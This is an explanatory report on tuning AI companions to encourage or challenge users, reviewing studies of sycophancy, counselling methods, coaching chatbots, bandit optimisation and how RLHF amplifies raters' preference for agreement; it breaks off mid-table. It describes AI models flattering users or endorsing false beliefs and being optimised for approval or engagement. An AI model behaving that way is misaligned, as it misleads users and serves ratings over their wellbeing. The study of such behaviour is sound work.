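# AI companions that encourage or challenge their users, and whose goals the tuning serves

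## What does it mean to tune a companion's tone?

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses for company, emotional support or personal advice. Some companies sell apps for this purpose, including Replika and Character.AI, but far more people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. General assistants were not originally designed for emotional support, as Huang, Stodolska and Sultana note in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), but people still talk to them about loneliness and relationship problems. Both kinds count as companions because the definition depends on what the person uses the system for.

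A company can tune its companion to encourage users, challenge them, or switch between the two. It does this by changing the model's training or instructions to make some kinds of reply more likely. Users see only the resulting replies, and may want something quite different from them than the company does.

Estimates of how many people use AI this way depend heavily on the question. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts the share at 27 percent of American adults who use the internet. That figure includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including simply to amuse themselves. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which draws on a February survey of 5,119 US adults, reports that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support. Two charts from the same survey,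 *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) and *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), put companionship at 4 percent and emotional support among the under-30s at one in five. The Elon and Pew numbers are more consistent than they seem, because 38 percent of the Elon group, or about 10 percent of adults who use the internet, had asked for advice on personal matters. Of the Elon group, 83 percent had used ChatGPT and 8 percent Character.AI.

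### Tone and stance

A user writes to a companion, "I'm quitting my job tomorrow. I don't have a plan." Any reply has a tone, which is how it is worded, such as warm or cold, formal or playful. It also has a stance, which is how it responds to the user's view. It can affirm the decision, challenge it, or stay neutral, for instance by only listing reasons for and against resigning. Tone and stance can vary separately, as four possible replies show.

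| | Affirming | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Good for you! It takes guts to walk away, and you deserve so much better. Something great will turn up." | "That place has clearly worn you out, and wanting to leave makes sense. I'd hold off on tomorrow, though. What would you live on next month?" |
| Cold | "Resigning is the correct decision. Send written notice in the morning." | "This is a mistake. You have no income lined up. Do not resign tomorrow." |

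In the left column, the cold reply supports the resignation as firmly as the warm one but leaves out the praise. In the right column, both replies raise the same objection, the missing income, but most people would find the warm one much easier to accept.

There is decent evidence that a writer can change the tone of a reply without changing its verdict. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept those where the top comment said they were. A language model then rewrote each comment to be more "receptive", psychologists' term for showing that one has understood the other side while still disagreeing. The rewrites scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on receptiveness, and 97.9 percent of them kept the original verdict. In a follow-up with 200 people,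 rewriting raised the perceived quality of human comments by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. The gain for chatbots' replies was only 0.13 points, presumably because they were already more polite than the Reddit comments.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. It either praised the user or kept a neutral manner, and either shifted towards the user's opinion or gave both sides throughout. People found the flattering chatbot less authentic when it also agreed with them (3.55 against 4.03 out of seven), but found the neutral one more authentic when it agreed (4.09 against 3.71). If this holds up, the bottom-left reply in the table is the most worrying, since a user is less likely to notice it as flattery. The result needs some caution because participants barely noticed the difference in manner, rating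 the flattering version 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81.

A writer can make a reply warmer without changing its content, but training a model to be warmer may also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as how far a model's replies lead people to infer good intentions behind them. They rewrote the chatbot's side of real conversations to be warmer, while trying to keep the content, and trained five models on the result. Wrong answers to factual questions rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and by 11 when the user had stated a false belief. Training three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations did not consistently reduce accuracy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes how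 much of the loss to blame on warmth. In its comparisons, much of the loss came from the change in training data and would have happened without the warm rewriting. But it also found that rewarding models for empathy, a different training method, weakened their recall of facts. The size of the loss of accuracy is still in dispute, and it seems to depend on how a developer adds the warmth.

### Sycophancy and encouragement

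Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. If the person quitting has two years of savings and a job that is making them ill, "good for you" may be sound judgement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes genuine from sycophantic agreement on factual claims, where the distinction is easiest to make. In that paper, agreement is genuine when the user is right, and sycophantic when the model echoes a wrong claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give.

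In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a test for sycophancy in cases without a right answer. The user must have given some cue, such as a belief or a preference, the reply must shift towards that cue, and the shift must make the reply's reasoning worse, for example by dropping a correction or leaving out a relevant alternative. Warmth, politeness and empathy don't count on their own. The cold, affirming reply to the person quitting meets all three conditions, since it endorses the resignation and ignores the missing plan. Li and colleagues have tried the test on only 48 examples so far, so how well it works at scale is unknown.

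Studies measure sycophancy in ways that often don't line up:

- Some check whether a model agrees with a false claim, say by asking for the capital of France and adding that the user thinks it is London.
- Some check whether it endorses bad conduct, using forum posts where other readers judged the author to be in the wrong.
- Some look at whether the reply accepts the user's framing. A person who asks only for help wording a resignation letter has already treated the resignation as settled, and a reply that just supplies the letter treats it as settled too.
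- Some count excessive praise.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) would include emotions as well as opinions, since a reply can go along too readily with someone's anger at a boss as well as with their opinion of the boss (*Alignment Without Understanding*).

Different tests of sycophancy can give opposite results. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and the least on another. The first, SycEval, tests whether models give in when a user disputes a fact. The second, ELEPHANT, covers validation and framing in personal advice. Of the 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open capitulation on checkable facts and only one with quieter deference to a user's supposed abilities. This gap matters for companions because people mostly bring them questions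 whose answers can't be looked up. Of the 106 experts surveyed, 94 percent called sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts disagreed a lot about which behaviours qualify.

One response is to score the parts of sycophancy separately. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rates each conversation on two nine-point scales, one for agreement and one for flattery. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people rate chatbots' replies and found that their judgements clustered into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Even so, the softer measures pick up good manners along with deference. When Isley and colleagues made those Reddit comments more receptive, they also scored much higher for sycophancy, although nearly all still said the poster was in the wrong.

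Encouragement is a reply meant to strengthen a person's confidence or effort. It shares some vocabulary with sycophancy but little else. A companion could encourage the person who is quitting their job without endorsing resigning tomorrow. It could tell them they have a very good chance of finding better work, and suggest that they spend the evening on a budget and a list of people to call.

Praise is where encouragement most easily tips over, and Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, have worked out a formula for the tipping point. They give the quality of what the user said a score V between 0 and 1, and the ability one would expect of that user a score E on the same range. The praise that the situation warrants is then

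W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to human judgements. So warranted praise goes up as people do better than expected, but only to a ceiling. If P is the amount of praise in the reply, the excess is P − W, or zero when the reply praises less than it should. "Great job" is fine for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum, and excessive for an engineer who solves the same one.

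By this measure, 41.9 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies to moral reasoning contained excessive praise, against 0.3 percent of its replies to chemistry questions. Advice about quitting a job is much closer to moral reasoning than to chemistry. The formula can't detect a companion that praises too little, because it counts any shortfall as zero. Its standard of "too much" also partly reflects the researchers' own judgment. Two experienced schoolteachers who judged the same kind of replies agreed with them only moderately.

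### What shapes the reply

A companion's answer to the person quitting depends on several layers, some of which the company controls and some of which the user does.

The first way to tune a companion's tone is to train the model on example replies. The company shows the model conversations that contain the kind of answer it wants, and the model becomes more likely to answer that way. Ibrahim and colleagues used this method to make their warm models.

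Developers then usually train the model on a reward signal. Each reply the model produces gets a score, which often reflects what people liked, and the kinds of reply that score highly become more likely. Because people tend to like agreement, this can push a model towards sycophancy.

Companies can also tune a companion's tone through the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that they place before every conversation. This method is imprecise. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of eight models, a prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all of them but also made them withhold validation that the user deserved.

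Users can adjust a companion's tone themselves, for example by choosing a personality or writing standing instructions. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 28 percent of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them, and 16 percent had customised its personality.

Many companions also keep a memory of past chats and feed parts of it into new ones. Months of complaints about a boss can already bias the companion's answer by the time the user mentions resigning. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that sycophancy can grow as models adapt to earlier conversations.

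Finally, the model adjusts within the conversation, because everything the user has typed so far influences the next reply. Ye and colleagues quote figures from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which Claude's rate of sycophancy was 18 percent in conversations where users pushed back and 9 percent in the rest.

### Engagement, wellbeing and how to read the experiments

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure it from their own logs, which record how many users come back the next day or the next month, how many messages they send, and how long a conversation lasts. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for them. Logs don't record this, so researchers use questionnaires about mood, loneliness, social connection and satisfaction with life. People typically rate statements from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings into a score.

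A companion can keep users engaged without doing them good. Someone who quits their job on a companion's advice and then talks to it about money every night is a highly engaged user. *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'* (Iyer, 2025), a round-up of research, describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users in which those who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than the others. The app didn't necessarily make them feel worse, because people with little support around them were more likely to use it for companionship and may have been unhappy already.

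Researchers and companies assign people at random to find out whether a change causes an effect. In an A/B test, a company gives version A of its product to one random group of users and version B to another, then compares the two groups. Since chance alone decides who gets which version, a difference too big for chance to explain must come from the version itself. The test measures only the outcomes the company chooses to compare, so a company that compares only return visits will learn which tone brings people back but not how they are doing.

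Academic experiments work in the same way. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks. The three versions had identical instructions on tone and differed only in stance, so a difference in results between them is probably due to stance.

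Such studies usually report their results as an effect size called d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, and people with the neutral AI at 5.70. The gap is 0.19 points and the reported d is 0.20, so the standard deviation must have been a little under one point. By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

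Suppose one person is drawn at random from each group. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.20 means the person with the neutral AI would be the more satisfied of the two about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. In a separate experiment, the same team asked people how far the AI had validated them and recognised their strengths. The sycophantic version scored higher than the neutral one by a d of 0.73, which means it would be rated higher in about 70 percent of pairs.

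A small d can still matter, because a shift that hardly anyone would notice in a single person can add up when a company makes it across hundreds of millions of users. But d doesn't measure how long an effect lasts, and three weeks is short compared with how long people use companions. About two-thirds of the companion users in the Elon survey had already been talking to theirs for a year or more.

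## How can a companion decide when to encourage and when to challenge?

Counsellors, therapists and teachers faced this choice long before chatbots, and researchers have tested some of their methods. The methods with the best evidence usually combine encouragement and challenge in the same conversation, and often in the same sentence.

### Counsellors, therapists and teachers

For decades, many addiction counsellors thought they had to break through a client's denial. In confrontational counselling, the counsellor spells out the harm a habit is doing, disputes excuses, and gives unsolicited advice. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed a gentler method called motivational interviewing. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects back what the client has said, and asks permission before giving information. The counsellor hopes that clients will notice a gap between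 how they live and what they value and then argue for change themselves, so that most of the challenge comes from their own words.

*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* recounts how the method grew out of an accidental finding. Miller had trained nine counsellors for a trial of a treatment for drinking, and three supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed. The ranking predicted two-thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later. With only nine counsellors, the true figure could easily be much lower.

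*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993) compared confrontational and client-centred counselling. The researchers randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up in one of these styles or to a waiting list. Drinking fell by 57 percent within six weeks and stayed down for a year, and the two styles did about equally well. But clients resisted the confrontational style more, and the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match). Counsellors may have confronted the heaviest drinkers most, which weakens the correlation as evidence against confrontation. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids that problem, but with groups this small it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

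Therapists who use cognitive therapy for depression question patients' beliefs more openly. If a patient says "I fail at everything", the therapist might ask how last week's presentation went, a technique called Socratic questioning. Justin Braun and colleagues at Ohio State University studied it in 55 adults on a 16-week course of therapy, Healio (2015) reports. Observers rated how much Socratic questioning therapists used in the first three sessions, and patients filled in a symptom questionnaire at every session. When a therapist used more of it than usual with a patient, that patient's symptoms tended to improve more by the next session. Daniel Strunk, a co-author, told ScienceBlog that the quality of the relationship between patient and therapist didn't explain the result. But the study didn't assign the questioning at random, so therapists may have asked more questions when a patient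 was already getting better.

Teachers have a similar problem with criticism, because a student may take it as a sign of contempt. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014) tested a remedy called wise feedback on 44 seventh-graders, half of them Black and half white. The students wrote an essay about a personal hero, and their teachers, all white, criticised it in the usual way. The researchers then attached one of two notes in the teacher's handwriting. One explained the criticism by saying "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The other gave only the bland reason that the comments would provide feedback.

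About seven of the 11 Black students who got the high-expectations note handed in a revised essay, compared with three of the 11 who got the bland one. Among white students, the numbers were nine and seven. After adjusting for factors such as the quality of the first draft, the rates for Black students were 71 percent and 17 percent. The team's explanation is that Black students have reason to suspect a white teacher of bias, and the note gives them a better explanation for the criticism. In earlier laboratory studies that the paper describes, praising students before criticising them didn't help, and neither did high standards or assurance alone.

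The remedy doesn't always work. Troy, Moua and Van Boekel (2024) tried a similar message on 94 undergraduates and didn't reproduce the earlier results. One possible reason is that students have to believe the message for it to work. Yeager and colleagues left out students with D and F grades, who might have found it insincere, and students with A grades, who might have seen little to improve. A companion that tells all its users it knows they can do it doesn't exclude anyone in this way, and it may have very little information about what they can do.

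Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* that teachers soften or withhold criticism to protect students' feelings, which deprives the students of a chance to improve.

The psychologist Anat Perry makes a broader case for discomfort in a *Science* comment, *In defense of social friction* (2026). Perry argues that people need social friction, meaning pushback, criticism and misunderstandings, for moral growth and a sense of responsibility, as TechCentral.ie reports. For instance, someone who cancels on a friend at the last minute learns something from the friend's annoyance that they won't learn from a chatbot that accepts their excuse. Perry grants that developers could build AI to support people's long-term development, but adds that such aims "do not naturally align with engagement-driven metrics" (quoted in Neuroscience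 News). Cheng, the lead author of the study that prompted the comment, has a similar worry and told Stanford University (2026) that AI makes friction with other people very easy to avoid.

Perry's argument is plausible, but it isn't experimental evidence, and the drinking study is a reason for caution, since pushback can make people more resistant as well as more reflective. It's also unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to a machine, because a user who dislikes a companion's objection can close the app and has no friendship to repair. Trials that assign people to an affirming or a challenging AI can test this.

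### Coaching chatbots

*Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison between counselling styles using a chatbot called Roby. The researchers randomly assigned 229 smokers to one of two versions for two short sessions. One version used motivational interviewing. If a smoker worried about stained teeth, it replied that they wanted to look and smell good and could see smoking getting in the way. The other version used confrontation. If a smoker said they only smoked at parties, it disputed the excuse with facts about the risks.

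| Measure after both sessions | Motivational interviewing | Confrontation |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 2.94 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.41 |
| Engagement (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.14 |
| Intention to quit (0 to 10) | 6.26 | 5.91 |
| Confidence in resisting cigarettes (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 2.82 |

The difference in perceived empathy works out to a d of about 0.64, and the difference in intention to quit to only about 0.12. People clearly preferred the gentler chatbot, but it did little more than the other to make them want to quit. In an exploratory analysis, however, intention to quit rose more between the two sessions in the motivational interviewing group. The participants were mostly students, averaged 21 years old, and smoked about five cigarettes a day. The researchers didn't check whether anyone later quit. An earlier experiment by the same team, *Can chatbots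 help to motivate smoking cessation?* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2022), compared motivational interviewing with a neutral style among 153 smokers and found no significant difference.

In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 13 people used three versions of a WhatsApp exercise coach over six weeks. One version was instructed not to show empathy, another showed whatever empathy the model produced by default, and the third looked for remarks such as "I could have done better" and responded to them as a health professional might. Participants struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. But their step counts rose more on average with the empathetic versions, and their intention to follow the advice grew faster. With 13 people this could easily be chance, but it suggests that asking users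 which style they like may not reveal which one helps them.

The largest gap between use and results comes from Bloom, an exercise app with a chatbot coach. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 people to use either the full app or a version without the language model for four weeks. People with the full app spent more than five times as long using it as the others spent on their version. They also reported enjoying exercise more and being easier on themselves when they missed a goal, but they didn't exercise more than the others. In both groups, the share of people who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled. The team thinks the change in attitude might bring benefits later, but four weeks is too short to tell. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect on exercise.

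### A rule for when to challenge

Most tests of emotional support reward warmth and either ignore challenge or treat sycophancy only as a fault to reduce. The benchmark *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, August 2026) rewards models for challenging users well. In it, 28 AI models each held 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated users, whose lines another model wrote. AI judges then scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on ten abilities, including "Calibrated Challenge".

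The judges score this ability only when three conditions hold:

- The user has attacked themselves as a whole, as in "I'm worthless".
- The statement is plainly distorted, or the user is asking the companion to endorse a distortion.
- The user is not in a crisis.

Suppose someone who has just been turned down for a job writes, "I'm a failure. Nobody will ever hire me." A reply that agrees scores 1, as does a cold correction, such as telling them that this is all-or-nothing thinking. To score 10, a reply has to acknowledge the feeling first, then tentatively offer another view in the user's own words. Such a reply might be, "Getting that far and then hearing no is crushing. When you say nobody will ever hire you, does that seem true, or is it how tonight feels?" A reply that lists the person's achievements without acknowledging that they are upset would also fail, even if the list were accurate.

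A companion responds to the feeling before the judgement partly because the two call for different responses. The disappointment is real and has a cause, so a companion can accept it without agreeing that the person is a failure. The order may also affect whether people keep talking. Among the 28 models, those better at staying with an unsettled user without pushing a solution drew out deeper disclosures (partial correlations of 0.58 in English and 0.38 in Chinese), while those that scored higher on challenge drew out shallower ones (−0.54 and −0.30). Liu and colleagues compare this with therapy, where an interpretation that comes too early can damage the relationship. But they designed the simulated users to open up after empathy and to withdraw when a companion judged, lectured or rushed them, so the finding may partly reflect those rules. They haven't yet compared the results with human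 counsellors.

Calibrated Challenge was one of the two weakest abilities, even among the best models. The rule also covers only part of what users need. Someone who writes "I'm quitting my job tomorrow. I don't have a plan" hasn't attacked themselves, so the judges wouldn't score a challenge at all, and the benchmark's default when someone is upset is to validate them. The benchmark separately penalizes sycophantic validation and going along with harmful plans. Even so, training a companion to do well on this test would mostly teach it to challenge people who think too little of themselves, and would teach it much less about people who are too sure of themselves.

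### What the companion has to infer

The counsellors in the earlier studies knew that their clients drank too much, and the teachers had the essay in front of them. A companion may have only a few typed lines to go on. To respond well to the person who is quitting, it would need at least a rough estimate of five things.

The choice depends partly on how distressed the person is. Someone in a crisis needs support and a route to human help, which is why *CompanionBench* doesn't score challenge in those moments. Milder distress calls for a slower approach. *Adapting the Number of Questions Based on Detected Psychological Distress* describes a therapy agent that adjusts how many questions it asks for this reason. But distress is hard to judge from text, because some people joke about wanting to die and others write calmly when they are desperate.

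Whether a companion should encourage or challenge depends partly on how much is at stake. Quitting a job without a plan is much less risky for someone with savings than for someone whose visa depends on the job. The user may have mentioned neither, and a companion that assumes silence means there is nothing to worry about will underestimate the risk.

A companion can decide partly by whether the user could undo the action. A person can delete a draft resignation letter but may not be able to take it back after sending it. When an action is hard to reverse and waiting would do little harm, a companion can suggest waiting a few days without knowing whether the decision is right. This is bad advice when waiting would hurt the user, for instance if the job is dangerous or another offer is about to expire.

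Whether a companion should encourage or challenge a decision depends partly on whether the belief behind it is true. Someone may be quitting their job because they think their boss is about to fire them. The companion can't check that, and a belief can sound distorted and still be correct. Some people who say they are failing a course are failing it, and they need help with the course.

A companion can base this decision on what the user wants for themselves. If the user said in March that they wanted to save six months' rent before leaving, the companion can challenge them just by reminding them. This is close to motivational interviewing, since the standard is the user's own. But people change their minds, and a companion with an out-of-date memory could hold someone to a goal they gave up months ago.

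These estimates don't have to be very precise, but each one adds a chance of error. If a companion got each of the five right 80 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all five right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

One simple way to combine the estimates is to compare the expected benefit of a challenge with its cost. Let p be the probability that the plan is a mistake, r the probability that a challenge would stop the person from making it, and L the loss if they went ahead. Let c be the cost of challenging them, such as annoyance, lost trust, or putting them off a good idea. Then a challenge is worthwhile when

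p × r × L > c

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that quitting a job tomorrow is a mistake and, if it is, a 20 percent chance that an objection would change the person's mind. Objecting would then prevent a mistake 6 percent of the time, so it's worth doing if the mistake would cause more than about 17 times as much harm as the objection. Months without rent money would easily meet that threshold, but a bad haircut probably wouldn't. Distress matters mostly because a very upset person is less likely to take in an objection and more likely to be hurt by it. A gentler tone can reduce that hurt, so it's worth getting the tone right before giving up on the challenge.

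Companions rarely do this calculation explicitly. A language model usually produces a reply directly from the conversation, with any weighing hidden inside the model. Bloom makes one step explicit by first predicting which motivational interviewing strategy fits the moment, such as asking an open question, and then writing a reply to match. A developer can then more easily tell whether a bad reply came from a bad choice of strategy or from bad wording.

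Switching between encouragement and challenge can cause problems if users find it erratic. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 people chat for ten minutes with a companion that either kept one writing style or quietly adjusted its style to theirs at every turn. People were less satisfied with the adjusting version (d = 0.35) and, oddly, judged it less adaptive (d = 0.48). The experiment varied writing style, not stance, so it is only indirect evidence here. But a companion that encourages someone in the morning and challenges them in the afternoon could easily seem unstable too, unless the user can see why it changed. It may help to keep the tone steady and change only the stance.

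### Hearing one side of the story

A companion is likely to make its most serious errors when the user is quarrelling with someone else, because it hears only the user's account. The editor's summary of Cheng's *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* notes that conflicts usually have more than one side. In a quarrel, the user describes the conduct of someone who isn't there to correct the account, whereas the smoking and drinking studies concerned clients' own habits.

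An invented example shows how little such an account can prove. Suppose a user says that their sister started a fight, and that in quarrels like this each sibling is mainly at fault half the time. When the sister is at fault, the user blames her 90 percent of the time. When the user is at fault, they still blame her 70 percent of the time, without necessarily lying, since people remember the provocations they suffered better than the ones they gave. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sister is at fault after hearing the story is

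(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

The story has raised the probability only from 50 percent to 56. A vivid account may be far more persuasive than that, especially to a model with no other information. More detail from the same person doesn't necessarily help, because it all reflects the same point of view. Memory can make this worse, since a companion that has stored 20 complaints about the sister may treat them as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

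A companion can still be useful without deciding who is right. It can accept that the user is hurt and then ask what the sister would say happened. *CompanionBench* supports this approach by penalising companions that pass judgement on an absent person in a relationship conflict. But always asking for the other side would be dangerous too. A person describing a violent partner is also telling one side of a story, and asking them to consider the partner's view could keep them in danger. The companion therefore has to judge from a one-sided account how serious the accusation is before it can decide how neutral to be.

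### What it learns from

A companion needs feedback to improve its choices. It can easily collect ratings and track return visits, but it has more difficulty learning whether its advice helped, because the result may take weeks to appear and the user may never report it.

A bandit algorithm shows how much depends on this choice. It chooses repeatedly between options when nobody knows in advance which is best. It tries each option, keeps a running average of the scores, and increasingly favours the option with the best average. It still tries the others occasionally in case the early scores were misleading.

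Imagine a companion that helps people keep weekly goals, such as going to the gym three times. Each week it sends a user either an encouraging or a challenging reply. The numbers are invented:

| | Encouraging | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Weekly goals met | 30% | 45% |

Suppose the algorithm uses the current best option 90 percent of the time and picks at random between encouraging and challenging the other 10 percent. Half of the random picks also land on the best option, so that option makes up about 95 percent of replies. If the company sets the algorithm to maximise ratings, it settles on encouragement. Of 1,000 weekly replies, about 950 encourage and 50 challenge. The average rating is 8.4, and users meet about 308 goals.

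If the company sets the same algorithm to maximise goals met, the algorithm settles on challenge. The average rating drops to 7.1, and users meet about 443 goals. Both cases have the same users, available replies and code, apart from the number the algorithm maximises.

The company could also combine the two numbers. Suppose it divides ratings by ten, so that both run from 0 to 1, and gives ratings a weight w and goals a weight 1 − w. Encouragement then scores 0.85w + 0.30(1 − w), and challenge scores 0.70w + 0.45(1 − w). The two are equal at w = 0.5, so the companion encourages if ratings get more than half the weight and challenges if they get less. This threshold depends on how ratings are scaled. If hardly anyone rates below 5, and the company rescales ratings so that 5 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, the threshold falls to a third. An engineer could make that change without meaning to alter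 how the companion treats people.

Ratings also reveal differences between the styles faster than goals do. If individual ratings typically vary by about 1.5 points around their average, roughly eight replies of each style are enough to see a clear difference. Goals are either met or missed, which makes them much noisier, so it takes about 80 weeks of each style to see the difference between meeting 30 and 45 percent of them equally clearly. With weekly goals, that would take more than three years for a single user. The company would have to pool results from many users, which would show what works on average but not necessarily what works for a particular person.

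An average can hide differences between users. Suppose that five in every eight users are in good spirits and meet 60 percent of their goals when challenged, while the other three are struggling and meet 20 percent. The overall figure is 45 percent. If encouragement gets both groups to 30 percent, the best policy is to challenge the first group and encourage the second, which raises the total to about 49 percent. An extension called a contextual bandit can learn such a policy because it uses information about the user's situation to choose a reply. But its choices are only as good as that information, which depends on the same uncertain guesses about distress, stakes and goals. It would also have to keep sending challenging replies to some struggling users to find out that those replies do harm.

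In this example the style that people like less works better, but the coaching studies don't show that this is generally true. The smokers liked motivational interviewing more than confrontation, and it helped them at least as much. In the small exercise study, the more empathetic coach may have worked better, even though people often preferred the one without empathy. A company that wants to know which style helps its users has to measure that separately from which style they like. It also has to monitor how users set their goals, because an algorithm rewarded when users meet their goals could learn to steer them toward easier ones.

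## Why do companions trained on people's approval drift towards agreement?

The algorithm in the gym example chose between two ready-made styles of reply. Training a language model on people's ratings changes the model itself, so the raters' tastes affect everyone who uses it. This training is the usual explanation for sycophancy, and the evidence supports part of that explanation. How far a companion drifts towards agreement depends on who rates the replies, when they rate them, and how much weight their approval gets relative to other goals.

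### From ratings to replies

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the person who is quitting without a plan, "It takes guts to walk away" and "What would you live on next month?" The rater picks the one they like better. The company collects many thousands of such choices and uses them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people would like a reply. The company then trains the companion to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

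A reward model usually turns choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that people prefer A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If 60 percent of raters pick the flattering reply, its score ends up about 0.41 higher than the other's. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next in an idealised version of the training:

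new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here β measures how hard the company pushes the model towards high scores. If a model at first gives the two replies equally often, tuning with β at 1 makes it flatter 60 percent of the time, which matches the raters' choices. Higher values amplify the raters' mild preference, so the model flatters 88 percent of the time with β at 5 and 98 percent with β at 10.

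All this assumes that raters prefer agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) were among the first to check, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies that people had already compared, using 23 features such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. They then tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

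The same team wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The reward model scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that also explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 percent of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts at each.

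More recent work has found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement than this suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reexamined the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used. The preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points, with ties in the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. When they separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong, they found that much of the preference for agreement came from the first group, where agreement was appropriate.

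When users made unsound claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people are worse judges of replies to their own messages, because a rater who shares the mistake will like the reply that repeats it. The contrast fits that conjecture, though the datasets also differ in other ways. If the conjecture is right, a thumbs-up from a companion's own user is a particularly unreliable guide to whether the companion should have agreed.

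Approval training doesn't always increase sycophancy, even so. In the same idealised model, and for light training, the share of replies that agree with a false belief changes by roughly

β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing replies − average score of correcting replies)

where p is the share that agreed before training. Agreement therefore rises only on questions where it scores better on average. The change is also small when the model hardly ever agreed to begin with: at p = 2 percent it is about a thirteenth of what it would be at 50 percent.

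Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When they had a model produce several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Sharma and colleagues had similarly found that only some kinds of sycophancy rose during the training of Claude 2.

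### An example with two signals

Companies rarely train on approval alone. Imagine one that scores each reply for quality, Q, using experts who check the advice, and for user approval, U, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The person who is quitting could get an honest reply with Q = 0.8 and U = 0.4, or a flattering one with Q = 0.6 and U = 0.9. The company gives approval a weight w and quality the rest, so that

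score = (1 − w)Q + wU

| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
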